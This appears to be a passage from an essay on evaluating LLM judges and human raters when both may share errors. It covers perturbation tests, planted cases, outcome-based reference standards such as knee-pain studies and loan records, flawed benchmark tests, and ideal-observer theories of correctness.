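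Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower mean correlation, 0.206, in their main panel of ten judges (five small open-weight models with two prompts each). This made the ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. But three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) had a correlation of 0.56 on a benchmark of preferred and rejected responses, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

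This kind of overlap can also make weak evidence look strong. Hossain and colleagues compared two significance tests, one that treats every vote as a separate observation and one that treats each case as a single observation. In up to 28% of their comparisons, only the first test found a significant difference between two systems.

The effective number measures how much independent evidence a panel gives, not how accurate it is. Adding five weaker open-weight models to six frontier models raised the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right only 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies.

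### When the labels are wrong as well

All these studies treat an existing set of labels as correct, so a model that repeats an error in the labels is scored as right. They therefore cannot show how often LLMs make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the labels. Kohli, for example, counts a judge as wrong when it disagrees with the majority of 100 human annotators, but acknowledges that on contested items the majority view may be a preference rather than a correct answer.

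Kohli also estimates an effective number for people, with ten annotators worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, about twice the figure for the LLMs. But Kohli measures the annotators' errors against the majority of the same annotators, so any mistake that most of them made counts as correct. The comparison shows that people scatter more around their own majority than LLMs do, but it doesn't establish whether people share errors.

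Wrong labels can also create an apparent correlation between judges who share no errors. If 5% of the labels were wrong, nine perfect judges would all seem to fail on the same 5% of cases, so their error correlation and their effective number would both be 1. Two judges who each err independently on 5% of cases would show an error correlation of about 0.40 if 4% of the labels were wrong at random.

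Hossain and colleagues tested for label noise by flipping between 1% and 10% of the labels at random, which raised the correlation in their main panel only from 0.208 to 0.226. But that panel's judges were right only about 63% of the time, so their own errors greatly outnumbered the flipped labels. The frontier judges departed from the labels on only about 8% of cases, so a few per cent of wrong labels could account for much of the overlap in their apparent errors. The researchers also note that structured label errors could distort their estimates. In one of their experiments, they left every vote unchanged and reversed up to 20% of the labels, choosing the cases by how a group of judges with a known bias had voted. The apparent number of independent judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

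In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had several AI judges grade essays, dialogues and chatbot replies that people had already graded. On every set with graded scales, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. For essays by language learners, chance-adjusted agreement averaged 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and labels. The judges may share an error, but Rao and Callison-Burch point out that the same pattern could arise from noise in the labels or from the judges all being stricter or more lenient than the raters. On most of the sets the judges gave lower marks than the raters, who may have followed unwritten conventions.

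An evaluator needs answers that come from neither the raters nor the model to measure the errors they share. A small sample of cases checked against such answers may not be enough. If raters are wrong on 5% of cases, 200 checked cases will contain only about ten of their errors, too few to estimate precisely how often the model makes the same ones. Statistical models can estimate the dependence between judges without a checked sample, but they rely on assumptions instead.

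### Perturbation tests

A perturbation test compares two versions of the same case, so it doesn't require correct labels. The evaluator picks a feature that is irrelevant to the criterion and writes a second version that differs only in that feature. For example, "The treaty dates from 1951" could become "There is no doubt whatever that the treaty dates from 1951". Somebody else checks that the correct verdict is the same for both. Each rater sees only one version of a case, chosen at random, because a rater who sees both may notice the change and make the verdicts match. The model judges the two versions in separate conversations.

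Suppose an evaluator does this with 500 answers and gets these acceptance rates:

| | Plain wording | Confident wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 30% | 48% | +18 points |
| Model | 31% | 46% | +15 points |

Within either version alone, the model's judgements appear to match the raters' closely. Only comparing the two versions shows that the raters and the model both respond to confidence.

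The test gives a lower bound on error even though nobody knows which answers are acceptable. The true share of acceptable answers is the same for both versions. If it is 30%, at least 18% of the raters' verdicts on the confident versions are wrong. If it is 48%, the same is true of their verdicts on the plain versions. Whatever the share, the raters' error rates on the two versions add up to at least 18 percentage points, and the model's add up to at least 15.

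The test does not show which version the raters judge more accurately. They may be too trusting of confident answers, too sceptical of plain ones, or both. It also does not show whether the same answers misled the raters and the model. In every hundred answers, confident wording may have changed the raters' verdict on 18 and the model's on 15, and the overlap could be anything from none to 15. To measure the overlap, the evaluator needs several raters for each version of each answer, so that they can compare the changes answer by answer. The gap between 18 and 15 points means little, because with 500 answers per version each change has a standard error of about 3 points.

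The model's result also depends on the prompt, so the evaluator should test the model with the prompt that will be used in practice. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two candidate answers more assertive and measured how far LLM judges moved towards it. With an ordinary prompt, the probability that a judge chose that answer shifted by 0.04 to 0.11. The shift was at most 0.02 with the most resistant prompting method and up to 0.14 with the least resistant. Confident wording evidently affects some LLM judges, but the experiment did not include people, so it does not show whether they share the bias.

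Many perturbation studies have not used human raters. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used procedure that covers 12 biases. An LLM rewrites an answer, for instance by lengthening it or adding an invented citation, and the researchers check whether the judge's verdict stays the same. The edit must not affect the answer's correctness, but it must be large enough that it might change the verdict. Ye and colleagues count the absence of human raters as an advantage because it lowers the cost and removes a source of subjectivity. Leaving raters out is reasonable when testing whether a judge is biased, but researchers then can't find out whether raters have the same bias.

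The same logic applies to checks on whether probabilities are consistent, which are useful for forecasts, and to tests of framing and omission effects in moral judgement.

### People and models on the same items

A few recent studies did give people and LLM judges the same material. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested formatting with pairs of answers that had the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, with headings, bullets and bold type. Two people judged 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time on average, which is compatible with no preference because there were only 60 verdicts. Four LLM judges chose markdown for 73% to 97% of the same pairs, while a fifth, GPT-4o, was close to the people at 53%. These models are no longer new, so the size of the gap may differ for current judges.

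*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) asked people to compare original answers with versions edited to change their length or emotional tone. LLM judges had given the edited versions lower scores. On a scale where 3 means the two versions are equally good, people rated the completeness of the lengthened answers 2.96 on average, well within the margin the researchers had set for equivalence.

Other comparisons use real differences instead of edits. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), an LLM judge preferred the story by a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before it answers) in 59 of 60 pairs, while people preferred it 55.2% of the time. The judge had agreed well with human annotators on earlier material, so its preference appeared only when the stories changed. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* compared four LLM judges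 with two clinicians on whether each of 50 responses to incomplete medical questions showed appropriate caution.

| What differed | People | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Markdown or plain prose, same content (Soumik) | chose markdown 57% of the time | four judges 73–97%, one 53% |
| Length or emotional tone of an answer (*Inside the Unfair Judge*) | rated the versions equivalent | gave the edited version lower scores |
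| Story by a reasoning model or another model (*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*) | preferred the reasoning model's story 55.2% of the time | 98.3% |
| Caution in medical answers (*Evaluating medical AI under missing information*) | two clinicians approved 52% and 70% | approved 66–84% |

The first two rows report perturbation tests, which point to biases that the models have and people largely lack. The last two rows show disagreement but not who is right. The reasoning model's stories may in fact be better, and the judges look lenient compared with one clinician but not clearly lenient compared with the other.

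None of these comparisons found a bias of similar size in people and models. This is only weak evidence that such biases are rare, because the researchers were looking for faults in LLM judges and used people's reactions as the benchmark. *Inside the Unfair Judge* says explicitly that if competent raters had also marked down an edited answer, the judge's lower score would have been a rational response to the evidence. That is sometimes true, since a reader may have good grounds to trust a careful answer more than a sloppy one. But under this rule, a bias that people and models share could never count as a bias. The evaluator therefore has to decide from the criterion, before seeing any verdicts, whether a feature should matter.

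Missing a bias that only models have also matters less. Such a bias usually lowers the model's agreement score with the raters, so an ordinary comparison will detect it, whereas a shared bias leaves the score unchanged or raises it.

### Checking what the edit changed

A perturbation test assumes that the edit changed only one irrelevant feature, but edits often change more. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, showed that untidy writing can look like social bias to LLM judges. They took 3,822 short responses to questions that invite a stereotype. For example, one question says that one of two employees was exhausted by noon, without saying which, and asks who lacked stamina. Four LLM judges decided whether each response picked one person, the other, or neither. When the researchers introduced typos, informal spelling or missing punctuation, judges that had found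 a response neutral often decided that it picked someone. At noise levels close to those of real user text, this change was up to 120 times as common as the reverse.

An evaluator who used such a judge on messy forum posts would overestimate how biased the posts are. Noise changed about 2% of GPT-5.4's verdicts and up to 12% of verdicts from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. Ryu and colleagues note that they measured stability, so a changed verdict does not prove that the original one was correct.

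A test of how a feature of the text affects a judge needs a control edit, which changes the text about as much without changing that feature. In one of their comparisons, one condition added social-media fillers such as "lol" to informally spelled text, and another replaced the fillers with particles from Singaporean, Indian and West African English. The version with particles changed 12.0% of the Llama judge's verdicts, and the version with fillers changed 10.6%. Most of the effect therefore came from the informal text in general. Without the control, the 12.0% might have suggested a prejudice against those varieties of English.

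### Planted cases

An evaluator can also make cases whose answers are known in advance. *BabelJudge* (2026) damages good responses by cutting off the end, shuffling the sentences, corrupting numbers, removing names, or padding the text with repeated sentences. The original should always win. Padding is especially useful because it makes a response longer and worse, so a judge that prefers the padded version is rewarding length.

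If raters and the model both judge the planted cases, the evaluator can calculate their error rates and the correlation between their errors without relying on anyone's labels. The results hold only for the kind of error planted. A random change to a number may be much easier to spot than a mistake that a knowledgeable writer made and believed, so raters and models that catch nearly every planted error may still miss the same natural ones.

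The judges Soumik tested preferred a complete answer to a truncated copy in 88% to 100% of cases, but no configuration agreed with people on more than 71% of ordinary comparisons between chatbot answers. Disputable human labels account for part of that gap, so it doesn't measure how much easier the planted flaws were to judge. Still, a high score on planted flaws is weak evidence of how a judge will do on ordinary cases. Real mistakes that careful readers missed at first and someone caught later would make a harder test than mechanical damage such as truncation.

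The "known" answer also needs checking. The medical study created its cases by deleting the second half of the patient's last message, on the assumption that a good response would then acknowledge the missing information. When the study's author, a physician, reviewed the 33 shortened messages used in the human comparison, 14 were still answerable. Seven were non-clinical requests, such as rewriting a text. On the items that passed the review, the gap between the judges' approval rate and the human panel's grew from 21 to 29 points, so the faulty cases had made it look smaller.

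### Biases nobody thought to vary

Perturbation tests and planted cases both start from a list of suspected errors, and the list may be out of date. Researchers gave a lot of attention to position bias, an LLM judge's tendency to prefer whichever answer comes first. Soumik measured the difference between preferring the first answer and preferring the second, on a scale from −1 to 1, and found at most 0.04 in any of five judges. The preference for markdown reached 0.76 on the same scale, although formatting had received much less attention.

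A checked sample can suggest new features to test. The evaluator reads the cases that both the raters and the model got wrong, looks for a feature those cases share, and then varies it in new cases. For instance, if most of the shared errors involve answers that cite a source, the next test should add and remove citations.

Some shared errors don't depend on how an answer is written, so changing the wording won't expose them. Suppose the raters and the model both learned a piece of medical advice that researchers have since disproved. They will reject the correct advice whether it is long or short, plain or confident. To detect the mistake, the evaluator needs evidence about patient outcomes.

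## Using measurements and outcomes that do not depend on the raters

Some outcomes are recorded without relying on the raters. A borrower repays a loan or defaults, a patient reports pain, a program passes or fails a test, and most forecasting questions eventually resolve. If an evaluator scores both the raters and the model against such a record, the errors they share will be visible. But raters can influence a record without writing it, so the evaluator first has to find out how the record was produced.

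### Checking that the raters had no part in it

The evaluator should ask who produced the label, what they had seen, and whether a rater's decision influenced it.

Bringing in new experts to review disputed labels is not enough, because they may have learned the same mistakes as the first raters. What they look at often matters more. In the dental studies that Alkhattab and Bokhary reviewed, one commercial product for detecting inflammation around the roots of teeth had a sensitivity of 92.3% against a consensus reading of the same images, but only 47.9% against three-dimensional scans read blind. Results from one product don't establish how large the gap usually is, but some gap is likely because X-rays don't show every lesion. In a simulation based on a human jaw, lesions confined to the spongy inner bone were invisible on an X-ray if they were smaller than 1 mm near the incisors or 3 mm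 near the molars. Every dentist and model that reads the same X-ray will miss such lesions.

Whether a measurement is independent also depends on the model being evaluated. A three-dimensional scan is not an independent check on a model that takes that scan as input. In Alkhattab and Bokhary's review, none of the models that took such scans as input had a reference independent of the scan.

A rater's decision can also determine which cases have a label. Examining tissue under a microscope would be a better reference standard than any scan, but surgeons take tissue only from patients who seem to need an operation. The labelled cases then leave out people whose disease everyone missed.

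| Reference standard | Who produced it | What they had seen | How a rater's decision could influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading of the X-ray that the model reads | A dentist | The model's own input | The label is the rater's decision |
| Three-dimensional scan, read blind | Another dentist | Separate evidence | Dentists may choose whom to scan |
| Reported pain | The patient | Their own symptoms, perhaps also a diagnosis | The diagnosis may affect how patients describe their pain |
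| Loan repayment | The borrower | Not applicable | Loan officers choose who gets a loan |

A standard can pass all these checks and still be inaccurate or measure the wrong thing.

### Predicting pain instead of the radiologist's grade

Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, using signs such as bony spurs and a narrowed gap between the bones. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. Stress or other causes outside the knee might explain the difference, or the grade might leave out a source of pain inside the knee. A model trained to match the radiologists can't show which explanation is right, because it learns to leave out the same things.

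Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) describes a neural network that the computer scientist Jure Leskovec and colleagues at four US universities trained on knee X-rays from a study of more than 4,000 people. They used each patient's own pain score as the main training target and tested the network on patients whose data had not been used to train it.

Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients', on a scale from 0 to 100. Among patients with the same radiologist's grade, the gap was 9.7 points, so the grade explained only 9% of the original gap. Among patients for whom the network predicted the same pain, the gap was 6.1 points, so the network's prediction explained 43%. According to slides on the National Academies website, the network's prediction also explained 2.0 times as much of the pain gap by income as the grade did, and 3.6 times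 as much of the gap by education.

If the researchers had scored their network against the radiologists' grades, this extra information would have counted as error, as Model B's correct answers did. If doctors judged severity by the network's score instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for replacement surgery would double from 11% to 22%.

The choice of training patients mattered as well as the choice of labels. A network trained without any Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. Networks trained on mixed sets of the same size explained 4.9 times as much as the grade, on average.

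The study's technology is now dated, and its main interest is the design. Its conclusion is also less certain than some of the publicity suggested, such as Leskovec's statement to Stanford HAI that "the pain is, in fact, in the knee". The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain (the grade explained 10%), and the researchers could not identify which features of the image it used.

Later work on the same collection of X-rays, the Osteoarthritis Initiative, gives a reason for caution. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't* describes how researchers trained networks to predict from a knee X-ray whether the patient avoided beer or refried beans. The networks did better than chance at both by relying on clues such as differences between clinics and X-ray machines, and when the researchers removed one clue, the networks used another. Such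 a clue could explain part of the racial pain gap without having anything to do with the knee, for instance if clinics with older machines treated more Black patients.

Leskovec and colleagues checked for such problems. Their network still predicted pain better than the grade did within racial and income groups, and they found no sign that it relied on a single clinic. These checks make it unlikely that the network merely recognised race, but they don't rule out every shortcut.

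The study changed the criterion from visible damage to pain. A radiologist can grade the damage correctly and still predict pain badly, so the study does not show that radiologists misread the X-rays. In Thorndike's terms, the grade is a deficient measure of what makes a knee hurt. Evaluators may keep using such a measure because it is easier to get. According to the National Academies slides, X-rays with a radiologist's interpretation are easy to find, while X-rays with the patient's experience of pain are much harder.

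### When a new panel disagrees with the old labels

A more recent knee study replaced one set of expert labels with another. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to decide whether each of 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. Each student judged the images once alone and once with an AI assistant, at least 28 days apart. The X-rays came from a public repository of Osteoarthritis Initiative images, and the assistant had been trained on the repository's labels. The researchers chose images on which the assistant matched those labels only 70% of the time, so that students would sometimes have reason to overrule it.

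The students' answers matched the repository labels 60.4% of the time when they worked alone and 65.3% of the time with the assistant, a statistically significant gain.

The researchers then asked a radiologist and two radiology residents to grade the same images. They saw neither the repository labels nor the answers from the assistant and the students, and they met to discuss the cases they disagreed on. They gave 23 of the 50 images a grade of 1, which the study treats as indeterminate. On the other 27, the students were right 78.4% of the time alone and 80.8% with the assistant, a gain that was not significant.

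Baltay and colleagues checked whether the assistant had only taught the students the repository's mistakes, and their data do not support this. The panel disagreed with the repository label on 28 images. If the assistant shared the repository's errors, it should have agreed with the repository especially often on those images. It did so on 17 of the 28 (61%), compared with 18 of the other 22 (82%). The researchers had also fixed the assistant's mix of errors when they chose the images, so the set can't show which errors it would make naturally. They concluded that they had shown the effect of a contested standard, not of a shared error.

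They don't claim that the panel was right either. Before the discussion, its members' chance-adjusted agreement was only 0.18 on the five grades and 0.38 on the simpler question of whether a knee had osteoarthritis. The panel also graded more severely than the repository on average, so it may have been stricter without being more accurate. It was also only partly independent, since its members read the same X-rays as the model.

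The table separates the effect of changing the labels from the effect of dropping images. The odds ratio compares the odds of a correct answer with and without the assistant, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| Labels | Images scored | Odds ratio | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | All 50 | 1.23 | 0.002 |
| Repository | The 23 indeterminate ones | 1.37 | < 0.001 |
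| Repository | The other 27 | 1.14 | 0.087 |
| Panel | The same 27 | 1.16 | 0.178 |
| Panel, indeterminate counted as healthy | All 50 | 1.02 | 0.841 |
| Panel, indeterminate counted as diseased | All 50 | 1.11 | 0.271 |

On the 27 clear images, the two sets of labels give almost the same result. Most of the headline gain came from the 23 images that the panel could not classify, where the assistant steered students towards the repository's label. When the researchers kept all 50 images and changed only the labels, the gain was small and not significant, however they counted the indeterminate images.

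The assistant may still have helped a little. The confidence interval for the panel's 27 images runs from 0.93 to 1.45, which includes the original 1.23. After seeing the assistant's advice on those images, students corrected 61 answers and changed 40 from right to wrong, a difference that just reached statistical significance. The rise in accuracy from about 60% to 78% is less informative than it looks, because 21 of the 27 images were positive, so a student who always answered "osteoarthritis" would have scored 77.8%.

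When an evaluator has two sets of expert labels that disagree, it makes sense to report the system's score against each set and to report its results on the indeterminate cases separately. If a conclusion holds under only one set, more X-ray readers may not settle it, and the evaluator needs a different kind of evidence.

### Outcomes that exist only for some cases

Later outcomes seem to provide evidence that does not depend on the raters, but often only for the cases on which someone decided to act, a limitation known as the *selective labels problem*. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) explains that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that the evaluator is trying to improve.

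Suppose a lender's officers approve 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 450 of those repay. Of the 400 they refuse, 240 would have repaid, but the officers underrated these applicants for writing plainly. Model C makes the same decision as the officers on every applicant. Model D does too, except that it would also approve 200 of the 240.

| | 600 approved | 400 refused | Score on repayment records | True accuracy |
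|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | right on 450 | right on 160 | 75% | 61% |
| Model D | right on 450 | right on 360 | 75% | 81% |

The repayment records can't distinguish the two models, because Model C makes the same error as the officers and that error affects only people who never received a loan.

The lender could approve a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. If it approved 40, Model C would be right on about 16 and Model D on about 36. The lender would take on about 16 extra defaults, which may cost little compared with refusing good customers for years.

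Courts can't release defendants at random. In a 2018 study of bail decisions, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. If cases reach judges more or less by chance, lenient and strict judges see similar defendants, and the lenient judges' records include outcomes for people whom a strict judge would have jailed. An evaluator can let a model choose which of the defendants released by lenient judges to jail until its release rate matches the strict judge's, then compare the results. This method can't measure outcomes for defendants whom every judge would jail. D'Amour describes newer methods that Ben-Michael and colleagues developed and demonstrated on criminal justice data.

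### Outcomes that people influence or that measure the wrong thing

Even an outcome available for every case can reflect human bias. Researchers studying whether released defendants commit another crime usually have to rely on re-arrest data, and an arrest requires a police officer to notice the crime and act on it.

Suppose courts release 100 defendants in each of two districts, and 30 in each district reoffend. Police patrol the first district more heavily, so they catch 18 of the 30 there and 9 in the second. If raters and a model both believe that people from the first district are twice as likely to reoffend, the re-arrest data will appear to confirm it. Collecting more cases will only make this result look more certain. If that belief is also the reason for the heavier patrols, it helped produce the data that appear to support it.

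The evaluator can look for an outcome that depends less on where the police go, such as missed court hearings, which courts record every time, wherever the defendant lives. But missing a hearing is not reoffending, so this outcome helps only if the evaluator wants to predict attendance.

Some outcomes are poor proxies. A 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm for allocating health resources. According to *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, the study found that using health costs to measure the quality of predictions may put Black patients at a disadvantage. Costs depend on access to care as well as on illness. If two people are equally ill but one rarely gets to see a doctor, that person's care will cost less, and a model that predicts costs perfectly will rank that person as needing less help.

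The mistake in this example was to treat cost as need. No rater labelled anyone as healthy, and the cost records may be entirely accurate. A count of diagnosed illnesses would be closer to the target, but it has a milder form of the same fault, since people who don't see a doctor don't get a diagnosis. An evaluator can test a proxy by taking a small sample of people with the same proxy value and measuring the target directly, for instance by giving them all a medical examination. If one group is consistently sicker than another at the same cost, the proxy is biased against that group.

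### Answer keys and software tests

Benchmarks scored with an answer key or an automatic test still depend on the people who wrote the key or the test. *SWE-bench Verified*, a widely used coding benchmark, has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model writes a fix for each problem, and automatic tests check whether it works. The research organisation Epoch AI now rates the benchmark "Flawed".

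In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI recommends that developers stop relying on SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark that it created. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that reject working solutions. A model that wrote a working fix for every problem would score about 84% if the tests for those 82 problems all rejected its fixes. The best score OpenAI mentioned was 80.9%, so faulty tests could have accounted for most of the remaining gap to 100%.

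OpenAI's other main concern was that models may have seen the problems and their solutions during training. The two faults can reinforce each other. If a test requires some arbitrary detail of the original programmer's fix, a model that has memorized the fix will pass, while a model that solves the problem in its own way will fail.

The audit looked at problems that models failed, so OpenAI could find tests that reject good solutions but was much less likely to find tests that accept bad ones, because models pass those tests. An evaluator who wants to find errors that a model shares with the answer key has to check a random sample of the answers marked correct.

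## Defining correctness as the verdict of an idealised judge

Some questions have no answer key and no later outcome to settle them. One example, from Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, is whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs for medical experiments. If every rater and the model say yes, an evaluator who suspects that they are all mistaken has to explain what they are mistaken about.

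A common view in philosophy is that a judgement is correct if a suitably improved judge would make it. For a factual question, such as what an applicant earns, the answer doesn't depend on the judge, and a better-informed judge is only more likely to find it. *Ideal observer theories* in ethics make the stronger claim that an action is right because an ideal observer would approve of it, as Kawall (2006) explains in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*. On these theories, the observer's approval makes the action right, so there is no independent fact to check the verdict against.

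### What each version improves

Roderick Firth gave the best-known version in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). His observer knows every non-moral fact and can imagine them all vividly, including what everyone affected experiences. It has no personal stake and no favourites, judges consistently, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth limited the observer's knowledge to non-moral facts because a definition of "right" that relied on knowing what is right would be circular. In the pig example, the observer would know how much the animals suffer and how many patients the research saves, but would have to react to those facts as a human would.

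In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a procedure, *reflective equilibrium*, instead of an idealised judge. It begins with a person's *considered judgements*, the ones made calmly, with the relevant facts and a wish to decide correctly. The person looks for principles that would account for these judgements. When a principle and a judgement conflict, the person revises whichever has less support, and continues until they fit together. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) recounts one of Rawls's examples, in which he revises the seemingly plausible principle that whatever the majority wants is just, because it conflicts with the firm judgement that everyone has a right to freedom of conscience.

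The philosopher Norman Daniels later called this back-and-forth between judgements and principles *narrow* reflective equilibrium. In the *wide* version, both must also fit background theories, for instance from psychology or economics, that have evidence of their own. Any of these can be revised, but the process starts from the person's own judgements.

*Full-information accounts* improve a person's knowledge but leave their basic motivations unchanged. They are mainly theories of what is good for someone. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), calls a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind all the relevant facts. A fear of dogs that began with one bite might fade. Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), distinguishes what the informed person would want from what that person would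 want their actual self to want. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the real Lonnie to want clear fluids.

Both philosophers then build a theory of morality on this basis. Brandt asks which moral code fully rational people would support for a society in which they expected to spend their lives, and Railton asks what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) recommends theories of this general type for AI because human values are too complex to specify directly.

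In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) extends the idea to humanity as a whole. He proposes that an AI far more powerful than people should pursue what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's *volition* is for box B.

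In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition, because the less hateful person Fred wants to become would be horrified by it.

Yudkowsky describes three things that can make an extrapolation less trustworthy. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is, *muddle* is how far it contradicts itself, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain to the actual person. Fred would readily agree about the box, but he would need a long argument to accept some conclusions and could fail to understand others at all. Different people's wishes then have to cohere. This isn't decided by majority vote, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak,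 muddled one held by 60%.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano tried to make such a definition precise enough to state as a computation. His *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) describes a hypothetical emulation of a human brain in a simulated environment with powerful resources, and defines the goal as whatever values the emulated person eventually settles on. Christiano thought this was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results, though he did not consider it an adequate way to control an AI.

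A later proposal of his, HCH (for "Humans Consulting HCH"), replaces long reflection with assistance. A person answers a question with help from a machine that answers exactly as that person would if they had the same machine to help them. The person could split a hard question into parts and delegate each part to a copy of themselves, who could split it again. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sketches a chain of delegation in which people choose somewhat wiser successors to judge for them, and the successors do the same. The people at the start don't have to understand the questions that people further along the chain will answer.

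| Version | What improves | What stays the same | When it removes an error that all raters share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firth's ideal observer | Non-moral knowledge, imagination, impartiality, consistency | Otherwise normal human psychology | When the error comes from ignorance, partiality or inconsistency |
| Rawls's reflective equilibrium | Conditions of judgement, fit with principles and theories | The person's considered judgements, as a starting point | When the error conflicts with something better supported |
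| Brandt's and Railton's full information | Information, vividness, reasoning | Basic motivations | When the error would not survive the facts |
| Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition | Knowledge, thinking, character, growth in company with others | What people wish for, including what they wish to become | When people would disown the error and broadly agree in doing so |
| Christiano's reflection and delegation | Time, computing power, help | The psychology of the person who starts the process | When the person or their helpers would find the error |

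### Everyone can be wrong, but nobody can look up the verdict

All five versions explain how everyone can be wrong at once. If the raters and the model accept the pig experiments only because none of them knows how much the animals suffer, an ideal observer may reject them. In the agreement formula, *r* is then the share of cases on which the raters differ from the idealised verdict, and *q* is the share on which the model differs from it with them. The definition gives no way to measure either share, because nobody can consult the observer.

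Philosophers have debated whether this makes the theory useless. Kawall quotes Geoffrey Sayre-McCord's objection that we can't even begin to anticipate an ideal observer's reactions, because they would depend on subtle and long-term effects that nobody knows. People's estimates of the observer's view would then differ just as their ordinary judgements do, so the observer would provide no common standard.

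Kawall replies that we need only predict the observer's reaction, not share the observer's perspective. A biologist can predict what a bat will do without being able to echolocate. Certainty isn't necessary either, because most philosophers accept that people can know things they might be wrong about. Most cases depend on facts that people can discover, and conversation with others can expose prejudices we don't notice in ourselves. We can also look to moral exemplars such as Dorothy Day, who founded a house in New York for homeless people during the Great Depression. If a well-informed and virtuous person took poverty seriously, an ideal observer probably would too.

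This is a reasonable defence of everyday moral knowledge, but an evaluator looking for shared errors needs more. Kawall argues that people are reliable in standard cases, but shared errors are the cases where they aren't. People also choose exemplars they admire, who may share their blind spots. If the raters had all approved of the pig experiments, they might well have named a famous surgeon who performed them as an exemplar.

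An idealised judge is therefore a criterion and not a reference standard. An evaluator can ask experts, give judges more time or arrange a discussion, but must then show, rather than assume, that these real judges come closer to the ideal on the cases in question.

### Does the choice of improvements decide the answer?

If the evaluator specifies that the idealised judge is compassionate towards animals, the judge will probably condemn the pig experiments, but only because the evaluator has put the answer into the description. The same problem is less obvious when the judge is described as "reasonable" or "free of prejudice", but people who disagree about the experiments may also disagree about which attitudes are prejudices. Kawall prefers an observer who is virtuous as well as omniscient, and he accepts that this requires an independent account of the virtues.

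Firth avoids the most direct circularity by restricting the ideal observer's knowledge to non-moral facts, but requiring the observer to be "disinterested" and "dispassionate" is still a choice. Someone might think that a parent's partiality towards a child reveals a real obligation that a dispassionate observer would miss.

Another reply is to let people choose the improvements. *Virtues, Ideal Observers, and the Foundations of Normativity* proposes that psychologically healthy humans pick the traits of a semi-ideal observer, and that semi-ideal observers then pick the traits of the ideal one. Yudkowsky likewise wants to extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would want them extrapolated. Mutch, whose thesis defends an idealised form of subjectivism, argues that idealising is not arbitrary, since its purpose is to capture how people actually use moral words.

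These replies give a reason for choosing some conditions over others, but they all start from the ideals and usage of actual people. If everyone admires the wrong trait, a semi-ideal observer chosen for having that trait may well admire it too. An evaluator can reduce the problem by preferring conditions that have improved judgement on questions with known answers. If more time and better information make raters more accurate about facts, that is some reason to include both in the ideal. This method can't justify including compassion, so an evaluator who includes it should say that it is a moral assumption.

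### Reflection may keep the error

Brandt and the philosopher R. M. Hare objected that reflective equilibrium could merely make people's existing prejudices more consistent. It could even make them worse. Suppose a person considers ten cases involving animals, and a bias leads them to ignore the animals' suffering in eight, while they correctly give it weight in the other two. The simplest principle that fits most of these judgements is that animal suffering doesn't matter. If the person adopts it and revises the two exceptions, their judgements will be consistent but all wrong.

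Brophy sets out the usual reply that considered judgements have already been filtered and that wide reflective equilibrium adds outside evidence. Daniels required background theories to have support largely independent of the moral judgements they are used to assess. Research on framing effects, for example, might show that people accept an experiment when they read how many patients it saves and reject it when they read how many pigs it kills. That would be a reason to trust neither judgement until people had considered both descriptions.

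The reply works when somebody has discovered the source of the bias. It works less well when no background theory has yet identified the bias, or when the bias also influenced the researchers who built the theory. Full-information accounts have a similar limit. If someone learned a prejudice so early and so thoroughly that no fact can dislodge it, the resulting desire is rational under Brandt's definition.

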